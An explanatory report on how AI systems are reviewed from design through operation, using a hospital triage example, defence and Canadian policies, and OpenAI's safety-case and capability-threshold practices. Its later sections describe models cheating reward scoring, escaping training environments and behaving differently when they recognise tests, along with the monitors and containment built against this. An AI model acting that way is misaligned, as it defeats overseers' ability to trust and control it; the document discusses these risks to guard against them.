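# Types and triggers of review for AI systems, from design to operation

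## What a review is and the five types

Organisations that build, buy or run artificial intelligence examine a system at certain points to decide whether it may go ahead. Such an examination counts as a review if it has four parts: a question, evidence that bears on the question, named reviewers, and a recorded decision. A meeting where engineers present test scores but nobody makes a decision is a briefing. A manager who signs off without evidence is giving permission rather than reviewing the system, and nobody can later work out what the decision was based on.

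Reviews in older branches of engineering have much the same parts. *Technical Reviews and Audits* (Garlington, Endler and colleagues), an entry in a reference work on systems engineering, calls for reviewers who know the subject and are "sufficiently independent", and for criteria set before the analysis starts. Under NASA's systems engineering rules (NASA, 2023), a review is not finished until the board has circulated its report and minutes, the board and the project have settled their disagreements or have a plan to, and the official with authority over the project has signed a decision memo. Part of the purpose is to leave a record that people can consult later. Organisations differ in how binding such a decision is.

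An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A hospital wants software that reads a nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs in the emergency department and suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient. The *model* is the trained component that turns the notes and vital signs into an urgency level. The *system* is the model together with the data feed, the screen, the instructions to nurses and anything else that shapes the result. The company that builds the software is the *developer* and the hospital that uses it is the *deployer*, though one organisation can be both. A *safeguard* is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a rule that a nurse must confirm every low rating. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, such as the chance that the software and the nurse both miss the same heart attack. Someone must decide whether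 to accept that risk, and they make and record that decision in a review.

### Evaluation, monitoring and audit

An evaluation measures how a system performs, and might find, for example, that the triage model rates 94 in 100 heart attack patients as urgent. Someone still has to judge whether that is good enough for this hospital, compared with what its nurses manage now.

Monitoring means observing a running system. The US standards institute NIST, in the playbook for its AI risk framework, describes continuous monitoring as tracking unexpected issues and performance changes "in real-time or at a specific frequency". Even when it follows a schedule, as with a dashboard that refreshes every Monday, monitoring is not itself a review. Its output becomes evidence in a review when named people examine it and record what they decide. NIST also lists the activities separately, advising organisations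 to set the frequency of "monitoring, auditing and review processes".

An audit checks whether people followed the rules. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) contrasts audits with what it calls assurance. An audit, in this sense, examines a system's outcomes for compliance failures, usually after deployment. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. The paper acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for all of this. A more practical distinction between an audit and a review is that an audit ends in a finding about compliance, while a review ends in a decision about what happens to the system next. The triage software could pass an audit because it obeys every applicable rule, but still fail a review because it is too weak for this emergency department.

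### Where the practice comes from

Reviews at fixed stages developed in aerospace and defence, where design flaws found late are expensive to fix. The US Air Force Electronic Systems Division's *Guide for Technical Reviews and Audits* (1971) set out seven, from a system requirements review to a formal qualification review. Two of the seven were audits, which the guide already distinguished from design reviews. Design reviews checked whether the design was maturing sensibly, and the later audits compared the finished item with its specification and drawings. The contractor and the Air Force each supplied a co-chairman. A stenographer took the official minutes, and the sample form for action items had a space for an assignee and a due date.

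These procedures did not guarantee useful reviews. Bennett (1987), in *Preliminary and Critical Design Review Procedures and Effectiveness*, cites a 1982 Defense Science Board task force that found most reviews lacked direction and gave more time to tutorials than to design problems. Bennett surveyed Air Force programme managers and engineers, and concluded that most design reviews fell short of what they could be, mainly because participants did not know what they were supposed to accomplish. The survey covers opinions from only one service, but the diagnosis is believable, since people who do not know what they are there to decide are likely to end up listening to a presentation. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, managers of major US defence programmes must still hold preliminary and critical design reviews, or equivalents, unless they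 obtain a waiver.

Reviews at software companies have a different origin. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* traces the company's launch reviews to a small group of experienced engineers who volunteered to advise other teams in the days or weeks before a launch. In 2004 Google gave the job to a full-time team that could sign off launches as safe. Launches were far more frequent than in aerospace. Google counted any new code that made an externally visible change as a launch, and sometimes had 70 a week. A team averaging five engineers handled over 1,500 in three and a half years. The team therefore gave low-risk launches, such as a feature with no new server programs and under 10% more traffic, an almost trivial checklist. By 2008 these made up 30% of reviews. Still, by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service at Google "had become a legend".

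Software teams also write post-mortems, which trace the causes of an outage and assign repairs. At Google, past failures helped shape the launch checklist, since every question on it had to be justified, ideally by an earlier launch that had gone wrong.

### The five types

Reviews of AI systems fall into five types, according to what the reviewers have to decide. In the table, a *candidate* is a version proposed for use, and the *incumbent* is the version in use now. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

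| Type | Question | Evidence available | Usual trigger | Usual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Should anyone build or train this, and in this way? | Plans, intended use, analysis of hazards, test plan, experience with comparable systems | A proposal to build a system or start a training run | Go ahead, change the plan, or drop it |
| Candidate review | Does this finished version meet the criteria set beforehand? | Test results for that exact version, often next to the incumbent's | A version that its builders consider finished | Accept, reject, or repair and test again |
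| Promotion review | Who may use this version next, and under what limits? | The candidate review's record, results of trials, readiness of staff and safeguards | A request to widen use | Wider use, limited use with conditions, or no change |
| Operating review | Is the system still fit for the use it now has? | Monitoring data, complaints, changes in the users or the setting | A date in the calendar, or changed conditions | Continue, tighten the limits, suspend, or retire |
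| Incident review | What caused this, and what has to change? | Logs, interviews, the state of the system at the time, records of earlier reviews | A harm or a near miss | Remedies with owners and deadlines, sometimes withdrawal |

Candidate and promotion reviews are the easiest to confuse because organisations often hold them in one meeting. In a candidate review, the organisation judges a version of the system, and in a promotion review it judges a use of that version. One version may need a single candidate review and then several promotion reviews as it moves from a pilot to one department and then to everyone.

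Hardly any organisation uses these five names. NASA, for example, spreads the design review over five meetings, from the mission concept to the detailed design. Its system integration and system acceptance reviews come closest to a candidate review, because by then the system exists and has test results. The operational readiness and flight readiness reviews serve as the promotion review, and the flight readiness review requires final certification for flight. Post-launch assessments and a decommissioning review cover the operating stage, while accidents fall under separate NASA rules on mishaps. The match is weakest for the middle types, because a spacecraft usually flies once. NASA therefore rarely has to compare a candidate with an incumbent already serving users, whereas a company that replaces its model every few weeks does so regularly.

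The second case is the responsible AI toolkit of the US Defense Department, which began calling itself the Department of War in 2025. The toolkit's one-page outline, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, has seven stages. Intake, ideation and assessment belong to the design review, when teams define the use, identify risks and ask whether AI suits the job. The fourth stage, development or acquisition, has no counterpart in the table because it is the work between two reviews. The fifth, testing, produces what a candidate review needs. The sixth, integration and deployment, includes operational tests and user training and matches the promotion review. The last, use, includes continuous monitoring and plans for retirement, so it informs the operating review. Incidents have no separate stage, but teams set up response procedures before deployment, record lessons during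 use and begin the next project by considering lessons already learned.

The only decision in that outline is whether to proceed after intake. The other steps produce documents and test results. A team could complete nearly all of them without holding a review in the sense used here, unless it added named reviewers and a decision at the end of the later stages.

The toolkit is also voluntary, according to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), although CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* asks teams whether they are using it effectively. Courtney (2026) recounts in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the 2022 strategy behind the toolkit rejected the idea that a single ethical review before purchase, or a final box to tick before fielding, would be enough. The department's priorities have since changed. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) asked for the latest AI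 models to reach its forces within 30 days of public release, created a monthly board that can waive non-statutory requirements, and told the CDAO to bring existing AI guidance into line. Courtney notes that permission to run software on the services' networks routinely takes three to six months. Teams facing a 30-day target have an obvious reason to skip a voluntary process with seven stages.

### Why evidence must match the stage

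A design review cannot use operating data, because the system has not operated yet. Vendors sometimes offer results from another hospital instead, or teams cite the previous version's good record. These results are legitimate evidence about the hospital or version they came from, but they count for the new system only with an argument that the patients, staff and software are similar enough. Reviewers should examine that argument separately from the figures.

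NASA lists the minimum evidence due at each review. The preliminary design review requires a settled plan for verification and validation, meaning the tests of whether the product meets its specification and serves its purpose, but no results. Initial results are due at the system integration review, preliminary results at operational readiness and settled results at flight readiness. The previous edition of the rules required results without fixing when the plan was due, which the 2023 edition corrected. This matters because a team that settles its test plan after seeing the results can choose the tests it has already passed.

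The opposite mistake is to accept early evidence late. A promotion review should have trial results, and a well-argued design document is no substitute for them. Another mistake is to judge earlier decisions with hindsight. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) draws on research into why students drop out and proposes "temporal observation discipline", which means that analysts should separate what people could know beforehand from what they learned afterwards. Paz's wider case for applying lessons from universities to AI rests on similarities between the two fields, and the paper does not test it on an AI system. This rule hardly needs such a test, because incident reviewers who blame a design decision for ignoring a fact that came to light two years later will learn nothing about whether the design review was good.

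### The triage assistant through five reviews

The hospital holds its first meeting, a design review, before any training. The head emergency nurse, two doctors and an engineer have a proposal, a list of ways it could go wrong and the department's triage records. The proposal would let the software reorder the queue by itself. They reject that and approve a version that only makes suggestions. They also set a written requirement that it catch at least as many heart attacks, strokes and cases of sepsis as the nurses do alone, both overall and among older patients.

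Some months later, the developer delivers version 1.0, and the hospital tests it on 20,000 past visits that were not used to train it. It performs better than the nurses overall but misses too many older patients with sepsis, so the reviewers reject it at the candidate review. Version 1.1 passes, but the hospital has not yet used it with patients or decided to do so.

For the promotion review, the hospital runs version 1.1 silently for four weeks, with its suggestions hidden from nurses. The results remain satisfactory, so the reviewers allow it on the day shift, for adults only, with a nurse confirming every low rating. The night shift has too few staff to confirm those ratings properly, so it has to wait for its own promotion review.

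The operating review falls due after six months. Accuracy looks steady, but nurses now overrule one suggestion in 50, down from one in eight in the first month. The hospital has also started taking patients from a nearby clinic that closed. Many of them speak through an interpreter, and the past visits used for testing included few such patients. The reviewers suspend the system for patients with interpreters until the developer has tested it on them, and keep it running for everyone else. They also order refresher training and schedule the next review in three months.

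Before that date, a man with a heart attack waits two hours because the software gave him a low rating and a nurse confirmed it with one click. He survives. The incident reviewers interview the nurse, read the logs and reconstruct the screen as it looked that afternoon. They find that the blood pressure feed had frozen and the screen kept showing the morning's reading without a timestamp. The reviewers give the developer two weeks to make the software block suggestions when data are stale, and the hospital stops using it in the meantime. The repair produces version 1.2, which needs a candidate review before any nurse sees it.

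## Design review, before a system is built or trained

Design reviewers can decide what a system is for, whether AI suits the job, whom it might harm, how much scrutiny it needs, which tests it must pass later and what would make the organisation stop. They have no way to tell whether it will perform well when there is nothing to test yet, as at the hospital's first meeting about triage software.

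A system's stated purpose has to be narrow enough to test. "Suggest how soon a doctor should see an adult patient" specifies the output and the patients, whereas "improve emergency care" gives a tester nothing to measure. A narrow purpose also lets later reviewers notice when staff have started using the software for something else, such as choosing whom to send home.

A team that already has a product in mind tends to skip the question of whether it needs AI. The Australian Government's technical standard for AI requires teams to consider it. Of the standard's 17 design criteria, 13 are requirements, including an assessment of "AI and non-AI alternatives", a cost analysis, an analysis of harms and a definition of how people will oversee the system. The standard only recommends involving users in the design. That looks like a mistake, since a night nurse could have told the triage team at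 the start that the night shift had too few staff to confirm low ratings.

Reviewers also decide the system's *risk class*, a category of harm or level of risk that carries duties under a policy or law. A tool that ranks emergency patients should face different checks from one that drafts meeting notes. A higher class means more work, so the team that wants the system should not choose the class alone.

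The tests also need to be in writing. The Australian standard requires agencies to select metrics during design and recommends that they re-evaluate them as the system develops. A team can do this and still fix its criteria in advance, provided it records each change and the reason for it before seeing how the candidate performs.

It is easiest to agree on when to stop using a system before anyone depends on it. The US defence toolkit's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* calls for a plan that sets conditions for automatically retiring the system. At its first meeting, the hospital could have agreed to switch the software off if it caught fewer sepsis cases over three months than the nurses used to catch without it.

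### Autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 policy. It requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding (making them available for operational use).

A programme office must first work out whether its weapon needs the review. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, if they can proceed without the operator. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects rather than people, and weapons that use only non-lethal,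 non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects. Under the directive, the acquisition chief must make programmes document each exemption, once before development and once before fielding.

If no exemption applies, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the request. For the review before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports the reviewers, and programme offices can ask the group beforehand whether their weapon needs the review.

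The officials check much the same subjects on both occasions, but they need different evidence.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement over the use of force | A design that gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations with the actual controls, doctrine and training |
| Failures and tampering | A design that reduces their likelihood and consequences | Working protections, plus monitoring for changes in environment, data inputs and use |
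| Testing | A plan for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Test results, including proof that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| The department's AI principles | A plan for keeping to them | Deployment and use that keep to them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

Before development, the officials also verify that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or ask the operator. They check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The directive requires that unintended engagements be reduced "to acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, not that risk be as low as possible, since a weapon that never fired would meet that standard. The officials who sign are therefore accepting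 some residual risk.

Approval does not automatically extend to later versions. A variant of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if it differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to meet, and if the difference takes it outside what the officials approved. For example, if they approved a weapon that attacks radar stations at sea, new software that lets it pick out trucks on land would change the targets and the environment, so the weapon would need both reviews again. A patch that makes the operator's display load faster would not require new reviews. It is harder to decide whether retraining the same target recogniser on new images every month would require them, because the directive does not quantify "substantially". The answer depends on how precisely the first approval described the weapon. If officials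 approved "a system for finding maritime targets", they will struggle to tell when a variant has gone beyond that description.

The first review also comes later than its name suggests, and engineers may have spent years on a design before three senior officials see it. In major programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, the department's decision to start full engineering work, and in other programmes it begins after the preliminary design review. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments.

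It is also unclear how often the process has stopped or changed anything. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised a clause that lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need. It also cited a department spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Perhaps no weapon outside the exemptions had reached formal development, or programme managers may have designed or classified their weapons to stay within the exemptions. If they did so by keeping an operator in charge of target selection, the policy influenced weapon design without any review taking place. The 2019 statement does not show which explanation is right, and it covers only the older version of the policy.

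### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must review software that makes or supports administrative decisions, such as whether someone receives a benefit. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, is a compulsory online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to manage it. The risk answers add up to a raw score of at most 169 points. Data (up to 55 points) and impact on people and the environment (up to 52) account for well over half of that maximum. The rest comes from the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

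The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points. A project that earns at least 80% of them has 15% taken off its raw score; otherwise, there is no reduction. The final percentage places the project at Level I (up to 25%), Level II (26% to 50%), Level III (51% to 75%) or Level IV (76% and above).

For example, a project with a raw score of 90 has 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If it has 62 mitigation points, a deduction lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves it to Level II, but with 61 points it stays at Level III. A team just short of 62 points has a strong incentive to find one more, which it might do by improving its safeguards or by answering the form more generously. The deduction matters less at the top of the scale, where a project with the maximum raw score would still have 85% after it and stay at Level IV.

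The level determines some of a department's duties under the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, including how far people must take part in decisions. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts or other suitable reviewers to examine projects at Levels II, III and IV. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, test and monitor results, and give people a way to challenge decisions. Only a new assessment can lower the level, even after a department has carried out its duties.

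The lowest level carries few requirements, as one completed form shows. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system used in handling claims gives a raw score of 30 and Level I, which requires neither peer review nor notice to the people affected. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, and scores from different versions are hard to compare because the questions and totals have changed. In an earlier edition, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asked 51 risk questions worth a maximum of 126 points. Thirty points would be 24% of that maximum, compared with 18% of today's.

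Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase. They complete it again before the system goes into production, to confirm that the answers describe what the team built, and publish the second set of answers as the final results. They must also update the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change.

Under the instructions, a team that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This flaw matters most in the first assessment, when the team may not yet know where its data will come from or how well the software will explain its results. Unknown answers make the project look safer, and the first score guides the consultation and safeguards during the build. The second assessment can correct the score, but by then the team may have built the system with too little scrutiny. Giving an unknown answer the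 highest score until someone can answer the question would be more prudent.

The questionnaire is also not a full design review. The department explains why it wants to automate the decision, and the questionnaire then classifies the project. Even the highest score brings heavier duties but doesn't block the project, so someone in the department still has to decide whether to build the system.

### Review as a condition of research funding

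Both governments intervene once an agency has started a project. At Stanford University, the review takes place when researchers apply for funding. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a board that considers how a proposed project might affect society. Researchers must complete the process before they can receive grants from participating programmes.

The founders made funding conditional on review because ordinary ethics review leaves a gap. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, an interview with the founders, Bernstein pointed out that institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in experiments, may not consider long-range effects on society. A computer scientist who trains a model on existing data may never need such a board's approval, but will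 usually need a grant.

Stanford has kept the process going. Waeiss, Huang and colleagues urged the US National Science Foundation to promote similar reflection in its own grantmaking, drawing on five years in which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) had required the process for its grants. Their full response, available from Stanford HAI, also covers administrative difficulties and changes to the process since 2020.

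Five years of operation is decent evidence that a funder can sustain a design review attached to its grants, but weaker evidence that the resulting research does less harm. Several of the board's founders wrote both the 2021 study and the later response. Comparing projects that went through the board with similar ones that did not would be a more convincing test. Research plans also change after funding arrives, so a proposal that satisfied the board may describe only part of what the team does.

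### From the product to the training run

An AI company's model can create risks before it is part of any product, particularly during reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The tasks may involve writing and running code or using other software. The model can learn to cheat the scoring or find a way out of its closed training environment.

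OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of ability. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. OpenAI applies the idea to a model that its developer may not be ready to deploy, so the context is the company's own computers and staff, and the argument has to establish that training the model there is safe enough.

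The new guidelines go further than OpenAI's earlier policy because they cover every frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model's capability level. In an update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had set two *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Systems at the High level need adequate safeguards before deployment, and only those at the Critical level also need them during development.

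In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the journalist 卜 reports that the documentation should explain how the company keeps training from producing bad behaviour. Staff and automated tools check the training data, adjust the graders that score the model and repair tasks on which it could earn a high score by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The documentation should also cover containment: several layers of protection around the practice environments and the research infrastructure that hosts them, repeated attempts by testers to break through, and records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. The last technical subject is live monitoring, which should catch as many cases of known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically.

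*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on the same guidelines by the Chinese technology site IT之家, includes a fourth matter. Staff should be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating training data for another model or grading its answers. Without such a record, the company could stop a faulty run and still pass its faults on to the next model.

The documents then go through a review that can block the training run. Another team member looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, to which the training team must respond. A head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run are held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can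 read the case, and auditors should have enough access to check its claims. The company should also have a plan ready for pausing all affected runs at once if a new problem, such as a security hole in the containment, undermines the argument.

An individual veto is a sensible protection against a group talking itself into going ahead, and a written dissent gives a doubtful leader a record to cite. But the people with vetoes all work for a company that wants the model, and the guidelines as reported set no level of risk at which they must refuse. The required monitoring may also miss new kinds of misbehaviour if it is built to catch known ones. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, since new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The company is putting the recommendations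 into practice and expects to revise them.

The word "continue" in the definition of a design review covers the decision to resume a paused training run, because that decision is about training that has not happened yet. Reviewers already have logs and test results from the run, as they would in a later review. Those results are evidence about the model as it was at the pause, so the safety case has to include an argument from them to what further training might produce.

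### A model whose uses nobody knows yet

General-purpose models are hard to review at the design stage. Reviewers usually start by asking what a system is for and whom it will affect, but for these models those questions have thousands of possible answers. When a company approves the training run for a model that will write text and code and operate other software, it cannot know whether customers will use the model to draft letters, plan cancer treatment or break into computers.

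Neither government process could handle such a model apart from a specific use. The Canadian questionnaire asks which administrative decision the software will make or support, and there is no such decision to name. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, and its exemptions depend on how the department intends to use them. The directive would cover a language model used in a targeting system but not the same model used to write supply reports in an office.

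Before training a model, a company can examine the safety of the run itself, predict which dangerous abilities the model might gain, choose tests for them, and decide which results would require training to stop. It can also leave certain material out of the training data and rule out certain uses. Smaller runs can supply some evidence. OpenAI, which had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. Someone still has to argue that the small model resembles the large one, and that argument is most likely to fail for abilities that appear only at a larger scale.

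Whoever builds something with the model then decides its purpose. A hospital using it to build a triage assistant needs its own design review, covering its own patients, alternatives and tests. The developer's safety case for the training run would include almost no evidence about whether the model can recognise sepsis. The Australian standard likewise requires agencies to consider the particular issues of reusing off-the-shelf and pre-trained models.

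This division leaves a gap when, for example, someone at home asks a chatbot about chest pain. No hospital or department has reviewed that use, and the developer approved the training run without a particular patient in mind. Later decisions about who may use the model, and for what, have to cover such cases. A design review of a general-purpose model can therefore justify starting a training run, but a company that presents it as approval of every later use overstates what was reviewed.

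### Is early review just guesswork?

Sceptics can fairly object that reviewers are guessing about a system that does not exist yet. The Canadian government itself accepts that people cannot easily anticipate all the risks of automated decisions during development. A confident early guess may do more harm than no guess, because a team whose system is rated low-risk will look less hard for problems later. Early review can also stop a useful idea because of an imagined harm.

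The usual reason given for reviewing a system at this stage is that changes are easiest to make then. For some choices that is clearly true. Before training, a team can remove a dubious set of records from its data by editing a list. Afterwards, it may have to retrain and retest the model to be confident that the records no longer influence it. If the triage software had been allowed to reorder the queue by itself, the hospital might have planned its staffing around that, and would then have had to hire nurses to reverse the decision. People also find it harder to abandon a project after they have spent a large budget and promised results.

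The case for design review is weaker for things that stay easy to change. A hospital can reword a warning or withdraw one ward's access in an afternoon, and it will choose better after watching nurses use the software. Design reviewers would be guessing at the wording, so their time is better spent on the data, how the model's behaviour is scored, which decisions the model may make without a person, and whether to build the system at all.

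Reviewers' guesses are also more useful when they are written specifically enough that later results could prove them wrong. No result could disprove "The system may be biased," for example. A reviewer could instead write, "It will miss more cases of sepsis in patients over 75 than in younger adults, because the records contain few older patients." The developer would then know which data to collect, and the tester would know which patients to count.

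## Candidate review, which judges one version

Once a version is finished, testers can check the predictions that design reviewers wrote down. In a candidate review, named people decide whether that version meets the criteria they set beforehand.

The developer has to freeze the candidate before testing it. If engineers test a version on Tuesday and fix a bug in it on Thursday, Tuesday's results apply to a version that is no longer the candidate.

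Reviewers settle the test data and the criteria before anyone sees a result, because a team can fit a model to cases it has seen and can get lucky even with cases it hasn't. Suppose a team tries 20 versions that are no better than the incumbent, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking clearly better by chance. If the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version will look clearly better. Teams therefore keep a *locked* test set, which they do not use for training or for choosing between drafts. Reviewers should still ask how many earlier candidates were tested on the same set.

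### A margin of five tickets

*Statistical Software Engineering with Tuned Variables* (Busany, 2026) describes an assistant that answers customer-support tickets. Engineers can change its model, its prompt, how many documents it looks up and how many earlier messages it reads. The incumbent version scores 0.840 on 500 locked tickets, which means 420 correct answers if each ticket is marked either right or wrong.

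A candidate replaces the incumbent only if it improves quality by at least 0.010, keeps biased answers under 5% and hallucinations (made-up statements) under 3%, and has acceptable cost and speed. If the evidence is inconclusive, the reviewers defer the decision and the incumbent stays. The example has three candidates, here called A, B and C. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have moved the measured gain.

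| Candidate | Gain in quality | Other evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 (0.012 to 0.028) | Bias rate between 0.038 and 0.062, against a limit of 0.05 | Fail |
| B | 0.005 (−0.003 to 0.013) | Safe | Defer |
| C | 0.018 (0.011 to 0.025) | Within the limits on safety, cost and speed | Pass |

Candidate A fails despite having the largest gain. Its bias rate could be on either side of the limit, so one could argue for deferring the decision. By failing it, Busany requires evidence that a candidate meets the limit, which is a sensible default for safety. The developer should still know that a larger test might show that Candidate A meets it.

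The 0.010 is a required gain. A separate setting controls how much worse a candidate may be on some measure and still count as better overall. If 0.010 were a tolerated loss, candidate B would pass the quality test, because its interval goes no lower than −0.003. Tolerating a small loss can be reasonable when the new version costs half as much or closes a security hole. Reviewers need to write down whether they mean a required gain or a tolerated loss.

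On 500 tickets, a gain of 0.010 is five tickets. The incumbent's own score is less certain than that. Another 500 tickets of the same kind would include some harder and some easier ones, and the usual measure of that variation is the standard error:

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 500) ≈ 0.016

That is about eight tickets. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so the incumbent's true score could plausibly be from 0.81 to 0.87. Testing the two versions on separate sets of tickets would make the comparison less certain, because both scores would vary. The interval around candidate C's gain would then extend about 0.044, or 22 tickets, in each direction.

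Comparing the versions ticket by ticket helps a good deal. Both answer the same 500 tickets, and the tickets that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, whether they were hard or easy. Only the disagreements matter. Suppose candidate C corrects 19 of the incumbent's mistakes and makes 10 new ones. Its net gain is nine tickets, or 0.018, with a standard error of:

√(29 − 9²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.011

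The interval now extends 0.021 each way, less than half as far as before. It runs from −0.003 to 0.039, so the reviewers would still have to defer.

Even if C corrected nine mistakes and made no new ones, its interval would run from 0.006 to 0.030, with the low end below the required 0.010. Busany's published intervals are therefore narrower than 500 right-or-wrong tickets can produce. Partial-credit marking could explain them, or the numbers may only illustrate the rule. Busany leaves the details of a statistical gate for noisy AI tests to later work. A sample of 500 is too small for a team that marks tickets right or wrong. At the rate of disagreement in the 19-and-10 example, the team would need about 3,500 tickets to put the low end of C's interval above 0.010.

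Safety limits also need more evidence than people tend to expect. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of answers contain hallucinations, the candidate can produce at most eight such answers in 500, a measured rate of 1.6%. Even if it produces none, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170. A shop might accept that rate for wrong answers about refunds, but nobody could accept it for a failure that might kill thousands of people. Tests for that kind of danger work differently.

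### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

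OpenAI can't test a model on a real power grid, so it runs automated tests as substitutes. It decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then considers the scores and any other evidence. It can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a closer investigation, such as attacks by human experts working with the model. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

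The scores therefore do not determine the group's decision, even though OpenAI sets the warning levels beforehand. The group can act on a danger that the tests missed, but it can also explain away an inconvenient score, which is why its written reasons matter.

In the ticket example, a weak test protects customers because the incumbent stays when the evidence is insufficient, but in a capability test it makes a dangerous model look safe. Testers who give the model poor tools, or let it refuse their requests, will underestimate its abilities. OpenAI therefore tests with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do.

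One working attack can prove that a model has a capability, but a failed attempt proves only that these testers did not succeed with the tools and time they had. To rule out the capability, a developer has to argue that a more skilled or patient attacker would also have failed. That is easy to argue for a model that cannot solve beginners' exercises and hard for one that solves nearly everything. For models in between, reviewers may be unable to show that the model has crossed the threshold or to rule it out.

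### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI reached that position on 7 August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. In its announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, citing a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

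Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and limits on network access and tools. Automated monitors had to check Astra's actions and written reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, taking actions through other software. The company also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

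The precautions delayed work and required extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, still described the evidence as preliminary. By then, a significant number of Astra tasks were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. OpenAI's two-week training pause followed a separate security incident that did not involve Astra.

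OpenAI reported on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that a model saw the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws.

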